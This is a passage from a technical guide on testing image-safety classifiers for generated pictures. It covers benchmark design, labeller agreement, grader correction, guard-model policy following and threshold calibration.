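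Zhang and colleagues based their 14 categories on the policies of seven companies and platforms. They started with 12,251 prompts, some from older datasets and some written by GPT-4o, and had GPT-4o rewrite them all for clarity. After removing near-duplicates, they ran the prompts through two open generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and dropped any prompt that failed to produce the intended risky element. This left 6,432 prompts and 20,792 risky images. People wrote down what made each image risky.

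By the paper's own measure, 74% of the images generated from these prompts were risky, compared with 32% to 55% for five older sets. The collection is therefore an efficient source of violating images for testing an output check. It is a poor guide to how often a generator produces such images, because it leaves out prompts that failed to produce them. The rewriting also made the prompts unusually tidy, while real users' prompts are closer to the messier ones in T2ISafety. The rewritten prompts have a perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, of 86, compared with 2,613 for T2ISafety.

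Prompt selection also affects the findings. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that worked on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which raises both models' scores. This weakens the evidence for their finding that more capable generators carry greater risk, with Stable Diffusion 3 the worst at 92%. HiDream, a capable model not used in the selection, partly supports the finding, as it scored 90%, against 79% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Li and colleagues found no such trend for toxicity, with 60% of Stable Diffusion 3's images safe, compared with 57% for version 1.4.

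Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that risks are easier to spot in prompts than in images is even weaker. A keyword filter cut the share of successful prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 79% to 12%, while the better of two image filters only cut it to 51%. But GPT-4o had rewritten the prompts to state the risk clearly, and the researchers had compiled the keyword list specially because existing lists missed too much. The set also contains no benign prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would have achieved the best possible score, 0%.

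Developers also tend to test a classifier on their own data, where it does best. Li and colleagues found that a classifier called Multiheaded had an F1 of 0.94 on its developers' dataset but 0.50 and 0.18 on two others. Their own classifier's score also dropped, but by much less. To keep the test fair, they generated its images from prompts they had not used in training. A team that splits a collection image by image can end up with near-identical pictures from one prompt in both the training and test sets.

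### Labelling the items

Labelling starts with written guidelines that define each category, list its exceptions and include example images. Several annotators then label each image without seeing one another's answers. In T2ISafety, two of ten annotators labelled each image. If they disagreed, a third also labelled it, and the majority label was used.

The annotators could give each image only its predominant category, which can make tests of separate classifiers misleading. If they labelled a picture of a bleeding man under a Nazi flag "violence", a hate classifier that correctly flagged it would appear wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by allowing several categories per prompt.

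Raters also need an option for when they are unsure. Raters for *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, choose between safe, unsafe and unsure, and grade severity on a five-point scale.

The team then measures how often raters agree. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who each flag 5% of images at random will agree on about 90% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

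Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for more. *DiSCO* (2026), a paper on making generators safer, had three annotators label 562 images. After the researchers set aside 52 images that at least one annotator had marked uncertain, all three agreed on 413 of the remaining 510, or 81%. On average, any two annotators agreed 87.3% of the time. Chance would have given about 51%, so kappa is (0.873 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.74, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. Setting aside the uncertain images raised the agreement rate, because all three annotators gave the same definite answer for only 73% of the full 562.

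*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) shows how far raw agreement and kappa can diverge. Its two annotators agreed on 89.6% of labels in one task and 95.6% in another, but kappa was only slightly higher in the second task, at 0.78 compared with 0.72. One answer was so common in the second task that chance alone would have produced agreement about 80% of the time.

Someone who knows the policy well should then settle the disputed images and write down why. If raters disagreed about whether a wound was open, the guidelines need a better definition, and the team should recheck earlier labels that relied on the old one. Dropping disputed images removes most of the near-boundary cases the team worked to collect, though it is tempting because it raises both kappa and the classifier's score.

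### Raters who see different harms

A guideline can define an open wound fairly well, but a demeaning stereotype is much harder to define. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset at Google called DIVE to find out how much judgments of harm depend on the rater. They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups, each a combination of gender, generation and ethnicity. The raters judged 1,000 images, shown with their prompts, on how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them. Each image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the groups.

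Agreement was very low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. This was partly because the researchers took the images from a public red-teaming contest and deliberately favoured those that had split an earlier panel of raters trained in safety policy. The figure would therefore understate agreement on a normal test set.

The differences between groups were real but modest. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, and only 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest. The gender and ethnicity gaps shrank when raters judged harm to others.

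Small average differences can still change the label on particular images. The researchers simulated panels of five raters, a realistic size for a safety team. Of the 450 images in the "bias" group, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels of everyone else would probably have passed. The policy-trained raters and two guard models also missed many bias images that the diverse raters considered harmful. The researchers had no demographic data on the policy-trained raters, so they couldn't tell whether training or background made the difference.

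Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, studied DIVE and seven other datasets, mostly of text. They used an international survey to group raters' countries by values. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural region helped predict their ratings even after accounting for demographics such as age and gender. Region did not add any predictive value in DIVE, perhaps because all of its raters lived in Britain or the United States.

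They also estimated that in most of the datasets they could check, about 10% of items would seem unsafe to most people from one cultural group and safe to most people from the others. In DIVE, the share was 13.9%. These estimates are rough because a group needed only three ratings of an item to be counted, and a stricter cut-off reduces the overall share to about 3%.

In DIVE, age, gender and ethnicity accounted for only about 9% of the variation between raters, so one rater doesn't represent the rest of their group well. A diverse panel is useful mainly for categories such as hate and stereotypes, and it needs several people from each group.

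### One answer or a record of disagreement

An output check has to show an image or block it, so the team eventually needs a single answer. The usual method is a majority vote, which can erase a minority's view almost completely. Suppose 10% of raters recognise a caricature as an ethnic insult and the other 90% see a funny drawing. The majority of a random panel of five would label it "violating" less than 1% of the time.

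The team could instead block an image whenever most raters in any one group object. Two text posts in Saakyan and colleagues' data show the problem with this rule. One attacked the Roman Catholic Church for being slow to change. All five raters from one cultural group found it harmful, but none of the eight from another did. The other post praised Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality", and 11 of 15 raters from one group found it harmful, compared with one of five from another. The rule would remove both posts, although many policies would allow criticism of a church and prohibit attacks on gay people. The service has to decide whom its policy protects, because counting votes can't settle that.

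DIVE's raters reported how harmful an image seemed, not whether it broke a particular rule. Raters labelling a test set for an output check should answer the policy question, because otherwise the classifier loses marks for following its instructions. The team should also keep every individual vote beside the final label. If raters agree on what a picture shows but disagree about whether it is demeaning, the policy probably needs review. *Pluralis v0.1* keeps one answer per country by asking raters to judge within local law and custom, which suits a service whose policy varies by country.

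### Validating an automated grader

People can't relabel thousands of new images every time a generator changes, so developers use automated graders, usually models that read images and text. A grader should be a different model from the output check, or it will tend to miss the same images.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of three graders from different companies and compared them with three human raters on 300 images. The rankings matched closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.94, and the scores differed by an average of 0.20 to 0.35 points on a five-point scale. This is good evidence for comparing generators by their average scores, but weaker evidence for another of the paper's measures, the share of images scoring above 4, because a small error can move an image across that threshold.

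The team needs to know a yes-or-no grader's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). Zhang and colleagues report only that their grader was 91.8% accurate. In a test with equal numbers of risky and safe images, that could mean it caught every risky image and passed 83.6% of the safe ones, or that it caught 83.6% of the risky images and passed every safe one. In the first case, if errors were independent, counting a prompt as risky when either of its two images is flagged would wrongly count about 30% of harmless prompts. Their grader is also given a description of the risky element to look for, so it could overlook a violation that nobody expected.

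To measure both rates, people label a sample of images the grader passed and images it flagged, without seeing its verdicts. Running the grader repeatedly can't replace this labelling. OpenAI takes the consensus of ten judgements for Images 2.0, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent mistakes. The labellers must also apply the same criteria as the current grader. OpenAI moved its Images 2.0 evaluation from matching a taxonomy towards judging the real risk of harmful output, and a team has to validate its grader again after a change like that.

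### Correcting the grader's count

A grader's flags include the violations it catches and the benign images it flags by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of 10,000 images. The true violation rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.94, or about 1.1%. Of the 200 flagged images, about 101 are violating and 99 are benign, and the grader missed about five more violations. If it had flagged only 1% of the images, the same formula would give a rate of zero, because false positives alone could account for every flag.

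The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimated error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both rates. If the team had measured them on 200 violating and 200 benign images, the interval for the true rate would run from 0 to about 2.3%, which is too wide to be much use. With 5,000 benign images instead of 200, it would run from about 0.7% to 1.5%. Extra violating images would hardly help, because nearly all the images being graded are benign. The paper's rule of thumb for dividing the labelling work gives about 22 benign images for every violating one in this example.

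Their analysis also shows that at a true rate near 1%, even this accurate grader gives a slightly less precise estimate than people would by labelling a random sample as large as the one used to validate it. The grader is worth using if the team can reuse its measured error rates for the next model, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this assumes the rates stay the same. If the new generator's violations are subtler and sensitivity drops from 95% to 60%, for example, the same 2% flag rate implies a true rate of 1.7%. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak graders. When sensitivity and specificity add up to only 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected estimate.

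A grader that flags nothing is the hardest case, because the images may all be fine or the grader may be unable to detect the violation. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true violation rate without independent human labels. People therefore have to check some of the images the grader passed. If they check 300 at random and find no violations, the true violation rate among passed images is probably below 1%.

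## Choosing a classifier and testing whether it follows the policy

A team can use a labelled test set to compare classifiers on the images it cares about. Published benchmarks help narrow the choice, but a high score can be misleading because some classifiers recognise what usually counts as unsafe and return the same result whatever policy the team gives them.

### Three designs

The oldest of the three common designs is a classifier that works on image embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a picture shows, so similar pictures get similar lists. The original safety checker for Stable Diffusion used CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and phrases in the same space. According to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), the checker compared each new picture's embedding with those of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "porn", and blocked the picture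 if it was too close to any of them.

Other classifiers of this kind train a small model on the embeddings of images that people have labelled. Both approaches fix the categories in advance, so a service that wants to start blocking cigarettes needs either a new concept and cut-off or new labelled images and more training. Exceptions are harder to add, because the classifier doesn't take the policy's wording as input. However the team words its medical exemption, the embedding of a breast self-examination diagram stays close to that of "nude".

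A guard model does receive it. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues explain the mechanism clearly in *Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a small guard model of the same name. The input has three parts: an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the image or text to judge. Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a raw score to every word it could write next. Shieldstral uses only the raw scores for "yes" and "no", and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

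score = e^(yes) / (e^(yes) + e^(no))

If "yes" has a raw score of 2.0 and "no" has 0.5, the result is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. With the default threshold of 0.5, the service would block the picture. The team changes the policy by rewriting the question.

Guard models differ in what they return. Google's ShieldGemma 2 also returns a score, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 returns a label and the LlavaGuard family writes a verdict with reasons. A label alone gives the team no threshold to adjust, but a team that runs an open model itself can usually recover a score from the probabilities behind the label. The models also differ in how much of the policy an operator can change. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* that LlavaGuard lets operators exempt or adjust its nine categories but not add new ones.

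The remaining design is a reasoning monitor, which writes out an argument from the policy before it gives a verdict. *SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes a model with three settings. In the fast setting, it gives a verdict and a category immediately. In the slow setting, it checks the image and any accompanying text against each active rule in turn, then names the rule the content breaks. The hybrid setting starts with a quick verdict and continues to the written argument only if the model's confidence is low. A reviewer can check the written argument, but a plausible argument can accompany a wrong verdict.

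### Delay and cost

The delay figures below come from Song and colleagues, who timed a range of models on the same task. They did not time embedding classifiers, which are usually faster than guard models because they are much smaller.

| Design | Time per image | What a policy change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding classifier | Usually the shortest | New concepts, or new labels and retraining |
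| Guard model with a direct answer | 0.13 to 0.28 seconds | New policy text and a new test |
| Reasoning guard model | 2.1 to 3.3 seconds | New policy text and a new test |

If a service's generator takes six seconds, the slowest of these direct guards would add about 5% to the wait, and the slowest reasoning guard would add about 55%. General-purpose models can take much longer when they reason. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, took 0.09 seconds to answer directly and more than 20 seconds with reasoning switched on.

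Such timings are comparable only within one test. Llama Guard 4 took 0.28 seconds in Song and colleagues' test but 0.118 seconds in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), which used different hardware and inputs. Nemotron, the guard model that paper introduces, took 0.076 seconds on the same inputs.

Some models are too expensive for a large service to run on every image. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) paid up to $49 to run Google's Gemini 3.5 over 4,000 social media posts and up to $63 to run OpenAI's GPT-5.6. At those rates, checking 4 billion images a week would cost up to $49 million with Gemini 3.5 and up to $63 million with GPT-5.6. A company that owns the model would pay less than the list price, but would still have good reason to use a smaller model for most images.

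Longer policies also take more time to apply. Gemma 4, an open model, processed 61 posts a minute when Majumdar and colleagues gave it only short category definitions, and 49 a minute when they gave it the full policy.

### Real-world and generated images

Many classifiers were trained on photographs, but an output check handles only generated pictures. To test whether this matters, Qu and colleagues searched a large collection of web images and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures, using 158 keywords for unsafe content. Three of the researchers labelled the results using 11 categories from OpenAI's policy for DALL·E. After they discarded unusable pictures, 10,146 remained, of which 4,048 were labelled unsafe. The three labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors are disagreements about the labels.

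These are the F1 scores for sexual content, the category that most of the classifiers cover:

| Classifier | Training images | Real-world | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | Not given | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NSFW Detector | Real-world | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | Real-world | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.87 | 0.83 |

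The Stable Diffusion checker was built to screen generated pictures but did worse on them than on real ones. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, did much better on them, as did LLaVA, an open general-purpose model. How closely a classifier's training matches its use seems to matter more than whether generated images are inherently harder to classify.

Qu and colleagues found two common causes of the mistakes: nudity or violence in a painted style, and several small pictures arranged in a grid. To test this, they took real unsafe images that the classifiers had caught, turned them into oil paintings of increasing strength, and separately cut them into grids. The classifiers generally missed more as the style grew stronger or the grid finer. However, only 17 original images passed the checks that the edits had not altered the content. The generated pictures also date from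 2024 or earlier. Newer generators can produce pictures much closer to photographs, so the gap may now be smaller for realistic images but remain for illustrations.

A team can check what data a new guard model was trained on. In the human-labelled part of Nemotron's training data, 99% of the images were real photographs or text on a plain background. Singh and colleagues present this as a strength, because synthetic training images are often blurry and lack cultural detail. It could be a weakness when the model has to check generated images. The model still achieved F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.71 on two benchmarks that the paper describes as heavily synthetic, so it does not generally fail on synthetic images. But those benchmarks test requests that combine an image with text, and an output check may have to judge an image alone.

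### Sexual content and hate

A classifier can have a good overall score and still barely work in one category. In 2026, Piao and colleagues tested newer models on nine of the UnsafeBench categories, with OpenAI's content policy in the prompt. The table gives F1 scores as percentages. SafeGuard-VL is their own model, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general-purpose model with no safety training of this kind.

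| Model | Sexual | Violence | Hate | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.6 | 13.2 | 0 | 22.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 51.2 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 43.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 24.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.5 | 69.1 | 24.5 | 41.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 50.6 | 72.2 |

Every model scored higher on sexual content than on hate. The gap was smallest for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at 11 points, and large for the rest. The old Stable Diffusion checker scored 78.5 on sexual content, a figure Piao and colleagues took from earlier work, and that was higher than all three existing guard models. A service that mainly has to catch nudity may not need a guard model for that category.

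The error rates that Qu and colleagues give for two classifiers imply that only about 16% of the images in their hate category were hateful. A check that flagged every image in such a set would have an F1 of about 0.27. If the 2026 test used a similar mix, ShieldGemma 2 and QwenGuard did no better on hate, as measured by F1, than a check that flagged every image.

Recognizing hate in an image often requires knowing what a symbol means, whereas nudity is usually plain to see. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both GPT-4V and another classifier, Q16, had failed to flag. They included swastika tattoos and the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates as a meme.

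Q16 missed 31% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the others, while GPT-4V missed 14% and wrongly flagged 43%. Q16's higher F1 score (0.53, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4V) suggests that it was the better choice. But a service most concerned with catching hateful images would choose GPT-4V, provided it could accept the over-blocking or send flagged images to a second check.

### The same pictures under five policies

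All of these results use one policy. In March 2026, Piao and colleagues introduced SafeEditBench to test what happens when the policy changes. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and had Google's image editor remove only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This produced 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures. A classifier that relies on the general look of a scene will give both pictures in a pair the same label.

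People then labelled every picture under five policies written by Gemini. All the pictures counted as safe under the most permissive policy, L1, while 59% counted as unsafe under the strictest, L5. One of L5's rules prohibited any picture of a kiss. L3 and L4 were closer to ordinary social norms.

QwenGuard-7B, part of the LlavaGuard family, scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark but 32.8 on SafeEditBench. SafeEditBench's original pictures came from LlavaGuard's benchmark, so most of the drop must come from the changed policies and the edits rather than from unfamiliar subject matter. The untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 48.7 on SafeEditBench, higher than the specialised guard.

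The specialised training also seems to have damaged QwenGuard's ability to follow instructions of any kind. When the researchers showed it a picture of a street and asked how many cars were approaching, with three answers to choose from, it returned a safety assessment.

In another experiment, Piao and colleagues fine-tuned the general-purpose model on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After training on L1, it labelled everything safe, which gave it 100% on L1 and 0 on every other policy. Every L1 training example was labelled safe, so the model only learned to give that label. This result doesn't show that guards memorise their policy, because any training set without violations would have the same effect.

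Training on L5 gives a fairer picture:

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |

The L1 column shows accuracy, because F1 is meaningless without unsafe images, and the other columns show F1. Training on the strictest policy raised the L5 score by 14 points and lowered L1 by about 7 and L2 by about 1, while L3 and L4 improved slightly. The losses Piao and colleagues report are modest, though they call them severe.

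The test is also small, with 62 pairs. A single picture changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, so differences of a few points between models mean little. QwenGuard's 52-point drop is too large to dismiss as an effect of the small sample.

### Counting policy flips

PolicyShiftBench, which Song and colleagues published in July 2026, has more policies and stricter scoring. It contains 265 images and 2,000 cases, each pairing an image with seven policies, one per category of harm. All but three of the images violate policy in some cases but not in others, so a model cannot do well by learning which pictures look dangerous.

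The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, is based on flips, which are pairs of cases with the same image and category of harm where one policy blocks the image and the other allows it. The model gets credit for a flip only if it answers both cases correctly. For example, two policies might allow an image of a syringe and a third might block it, which makes two flips. A model that correctly allows the syringe under the first policy and blocks it under the third, but wrongly blocks it under the second, gets one flip out of two, or 50%. The final score averages these percentages over all combinations of image and category, so an image with many policies counts no more than one with few.

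A model that always blocks or never blocks scores 0. Random guessing would score about 25, because the chance of getting both answers right is 0.5 × 0.5.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 2.08 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.5 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 |
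| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 |

The existing guard models score far below random guessing because they almost always give an image the same verdict under both policies, and so get one half of each flip right and the other half wrong. Their low scores do not mean that they judge images at random or worse. GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost no ability to follow a change of policy, so its written reasoning evidently did not help it apply the policy in the prompt.

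People did better than any model. Reviewers who had not seen the answers were right in 88% of cases under one group of policies and 90% under the other, while the researchers' own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, was right in 78% overall. When reviewers saw the official answers, they judged 95% of them reasonable, so perhaps one label in twenty is open to question. The gaps described earlier between written policies and rules could cause a model to be marked wrong for following the written policy.

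The 72.1 also averages two rather different results. Half of the cases use 16 policies from the same family as PolicyShiftGuard's training policies, and the other half use 12 policies that the researchers held back. On the held-back policies, the 7B model's accuracy was 70%, compared with 78% for Gemini 3 Flash, which also had the higher F1. PolicyShiftGuard kept its lead only on flips, by 70.4 to 55.9.

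Much of the difference comes from one unusual privacy policy. It is meant for a bank's identity check, so it blocks every image that does not show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in only 15% of the held-back privacy cases, while Gemini was right in 92%. PolicyShiftGuard-7B had apparently learned that privacy policies block identity documents, and it did not adapt to a rule that reverses this. The held-back set contains only that one privacy policy, so the failure probably had little or no effect on the flip score, which is the headline measure.

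### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a Policy Shift Score of 4.8. Song and colleagues trained it in two stages. The first used 3,000 examples with the order and numbering of the policies shuffled. This stopped the model from learning, say, that the third policy in the prompt is usually the one that matters.

In the second stage, they used 1,908 matched pairs. Each pair shows the model one image twice, once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. Ordinary training rewards each correct answer separately. The researchers added a penalty that compares the two:

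penalty = max(0, m − (block score under the strict policy − block score under the lenient policy))

Here m is a margin the researchers choose. Suppose m is 1 and the model's block score is 2.0 under the strict policy and 1.6 under the lenient one. The difference is 0.4, so the penalty is 0.6. If the lenient score falls to 0.5, the difference exceeds the margin and the penalty disappears. The picture is the same both times, so the model can create that difference only by using the policy text.

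The penalty was essential. After the first stage, the 7B model had an average F1 of 72.9. The second stage raised this to 76.9 with the penalty but lowered it to 59.2 without it, even though the training data was of the same kind. The second stage took well under an hour on four graphics processors. A team that records attributes separately from its rules can produce such pairs with little extra work, by changing a rule and finding the images whose labels flip.

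The trained model is also fast, because it outputs only "false", or "true" and a category number. Song and colleagues trained another version to write out its reasoning first, and that version's F1 was 12 points lower. Reasoning did help some models without this training. It raised Qwen3.5-35B's Policy Shift Score from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the delay from 0.12 to 13 seconds.

Reasoning also had mixed effects with Nemotron, raising F1 from 0.72 to 0.83 under a policy for a game but lowering it from 0.86 to 0.73 under one for a film. *SingGuard* reports that its slow setting followed changing rules with 74% accuracy, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B had not had SingGuard's training, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

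### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released newer general models since Song and colleagues ran their test, so the scores for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash no longer show the best that such models can do. The low scores of the older guard models may still matter, because services can keep using a guard model long after its developer has replaced it.

Among small guard models, Shieldstral had the highest average F1 on three image benchmarks, including UnsafeBench, at 83.8%, compared with 77.6% for the next best model. Calvi and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did less well on image-only tests, which they attribute to both models treating safety as a question about a conversation. A team should therefore test a guard with exactly the kind of input it will receive when checking outputs.

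Shieldstral also scored 91.3% on a test of unfamiliar policies, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a reasoning model nearly seven times its size. Shieldstral's training resembles the matched pairs in reverse, showing the model one item with two questions, such as whether a text promotes violence and whether it describes kidnapping. But the test of unfamiliar policies used only text, so it is weak evidence that the model would follow a new rule about pictures.

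### Does this matter to a service with one policy?

A service that rarely changes its policy and has no plans to ban pictures of kissing could reasonably ask why a guard's score on five invented policies matters. *SingGuard* partly supports this view, arguing that a direct judgement is already reliable enough when the policy is stable and the image is clear. Fine-tuning on one policy also works. It produced the 84.4 on L5, and QwenGuard's 84.6 on its own benchmark shows that a guard can be good at the policy it was trained on.

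Even a service's stable policy is seldom the one that the guard's developer used. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with the policy of the social network Bluesky. They collected 4,000 posts, many with images, and labelled them by hand. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from. Giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. The test used people's posts rather than generated images, but the policy was ordinary and stable.

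Newer general models did better on the same random posts, but they were far from perfect:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts violated the policy, so the recall figures are rough. If measured recall is 0.67, the true recall could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. The false positives are more informative. Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the benign posts. At that rate, a service that generates 4 billion images a week would wrongly flag about 60 million of them.

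When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules and exceptions to the short category definitions, these general models flagged roughly half as many posts and F1 rose by up to 25%. For a service with one policy, writing out the exceptions may therefore be a cheaper way to reduce over-blocking than buying a larger model, but only if its current model uses them.

Even a stable policy changes occasionally. OpenAI relaxed its rules on public figures in March 2025, and X tightened its rules on revealing edits within days of a scandal. If the classifier follows the written policy, a service can make such a change in an afternoon by editing the text, then spend the rest of the week testing it. Otherwise, the service has to collect new labels and retrain the classifier, and the old rule stays in force until that is done.

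A team can test which kind of guard it has by taking permitted images that depend on an exception, such as the 150 wounds from first-aid manuals in the earlier example, and running them twice, once under the real policy and once with the medical exception deleted. A guard that follows the text should pass nearly all of them the first time and block nearly all of them the second. If it passes 140 both times, it may still suit the service today, because the definition of gore it learned in training happens to allow medical pictures, but the team should budget for retraining whenever the policy changes. If it blocks 140 both times, the exception has almost no effect, and the guard will probably block the wound-care diagram the nurse wants.

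## Setting the thresholds

When a guard model returns a score, the team decides how high it must be before the service withholds an image. Teams commonly use 0.5, which can be a poor choice. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of text guards in Southeast Asian languages, the F1 scores of ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. The F1 score of Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model in the same test, hardly changed with the threshold, so a team using that model would gain little by adjusting it.

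### What a score of 0.8 means

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often violations actually occur, so that about 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 really are violating. To test this, a team groups labelled images by score and counts the violations in each group. Two hypothetical classifiers might give these results:

| Average score in the group | Violating, violence classifier | Violating, nudity classifier |
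|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 81% |

The nudity classifier is close to calibrated, but the violence classifier is not. If the service blocked every image scoring around 0.8 in either category, seven in ten violence blocks would be mistakes, compared with two in ten nudity blocks.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, the average gap between the score and the actual share, weighted by the number of images in each group. If the three violence groups contain 700, 100 and 200 images, the error is 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.186. A low error doesn't make a classifier useful. If one image in 1,000 violates policy, a classifier that gives every image a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated but catches no violations.

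Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, found a less extreme case among six general-purpose models tested on about 1,400 short texts. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other model. Conversely, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers in its tests but gave less reliable confidence estimates. It also reports how often a guard is wrong while more than 90% confident. This figure is useful because no sensible threshold will catch a violation that the guard scores as almost certainly harmless.

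All six of Hu's general-purpose models were overconfident. The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them to a probability. In the earlier example of a guard's answer, raw scores of 2.0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no" gave a probability of 0.82 for "yes". With T = 3, the difference in scores shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 and the probability drops to 0.62. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items, which cut the calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on Google's image guard, gives a scoring formula that includes a temperature and a second constant that pulls every score towards 0.5.

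Temperature scaling keeps the images in the same order and leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it changes no decisions at the default threshold of 0.5. At low thresholds, it matters a great deal. With T = 3, a corrected score of 0.02 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.0000085, so a team that applied a threshold of 0.02 to the raw scores would miss many images it meant to block.

Even a calibrated score is not necessarily the probability that an image breaks a particular service's policy. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes the scores as calibrated to the probability that content matches a category. In its current guide, OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film, which scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame does show violence, but many services would allow it. A team that wants the probability of a policy violation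 has to compare the scores with its own labels. The guide also explains that the model returns 0 for an image in any category that covers only text, so a 0 for hate means the model did not check the image for hate.

### Reading a precision–recall curve

Each threshold gives one pair of values for precision and recall. A precision–recall curve plots all of these pairs, usually with recall along the bottom and precision up the side. Three points for the output check in the first section, on its test set of 100 violating and 900 benign images, might be:

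| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 90% | 15% | 40% |

A perfect classifier would reach the top right corner, where precision and recall are both 100%. One that flagged images at random would produce a flat line at the base rate, here 10%. A team finds the recall it needs on the bottom axis and reads off the precision at that point. The curve also shows where raising recall starts to cause many more wrongful blocks. In this example, going from 60% to 80% recall adds 36 wrongful blocks, and going from 80% to 90% adds another 90.

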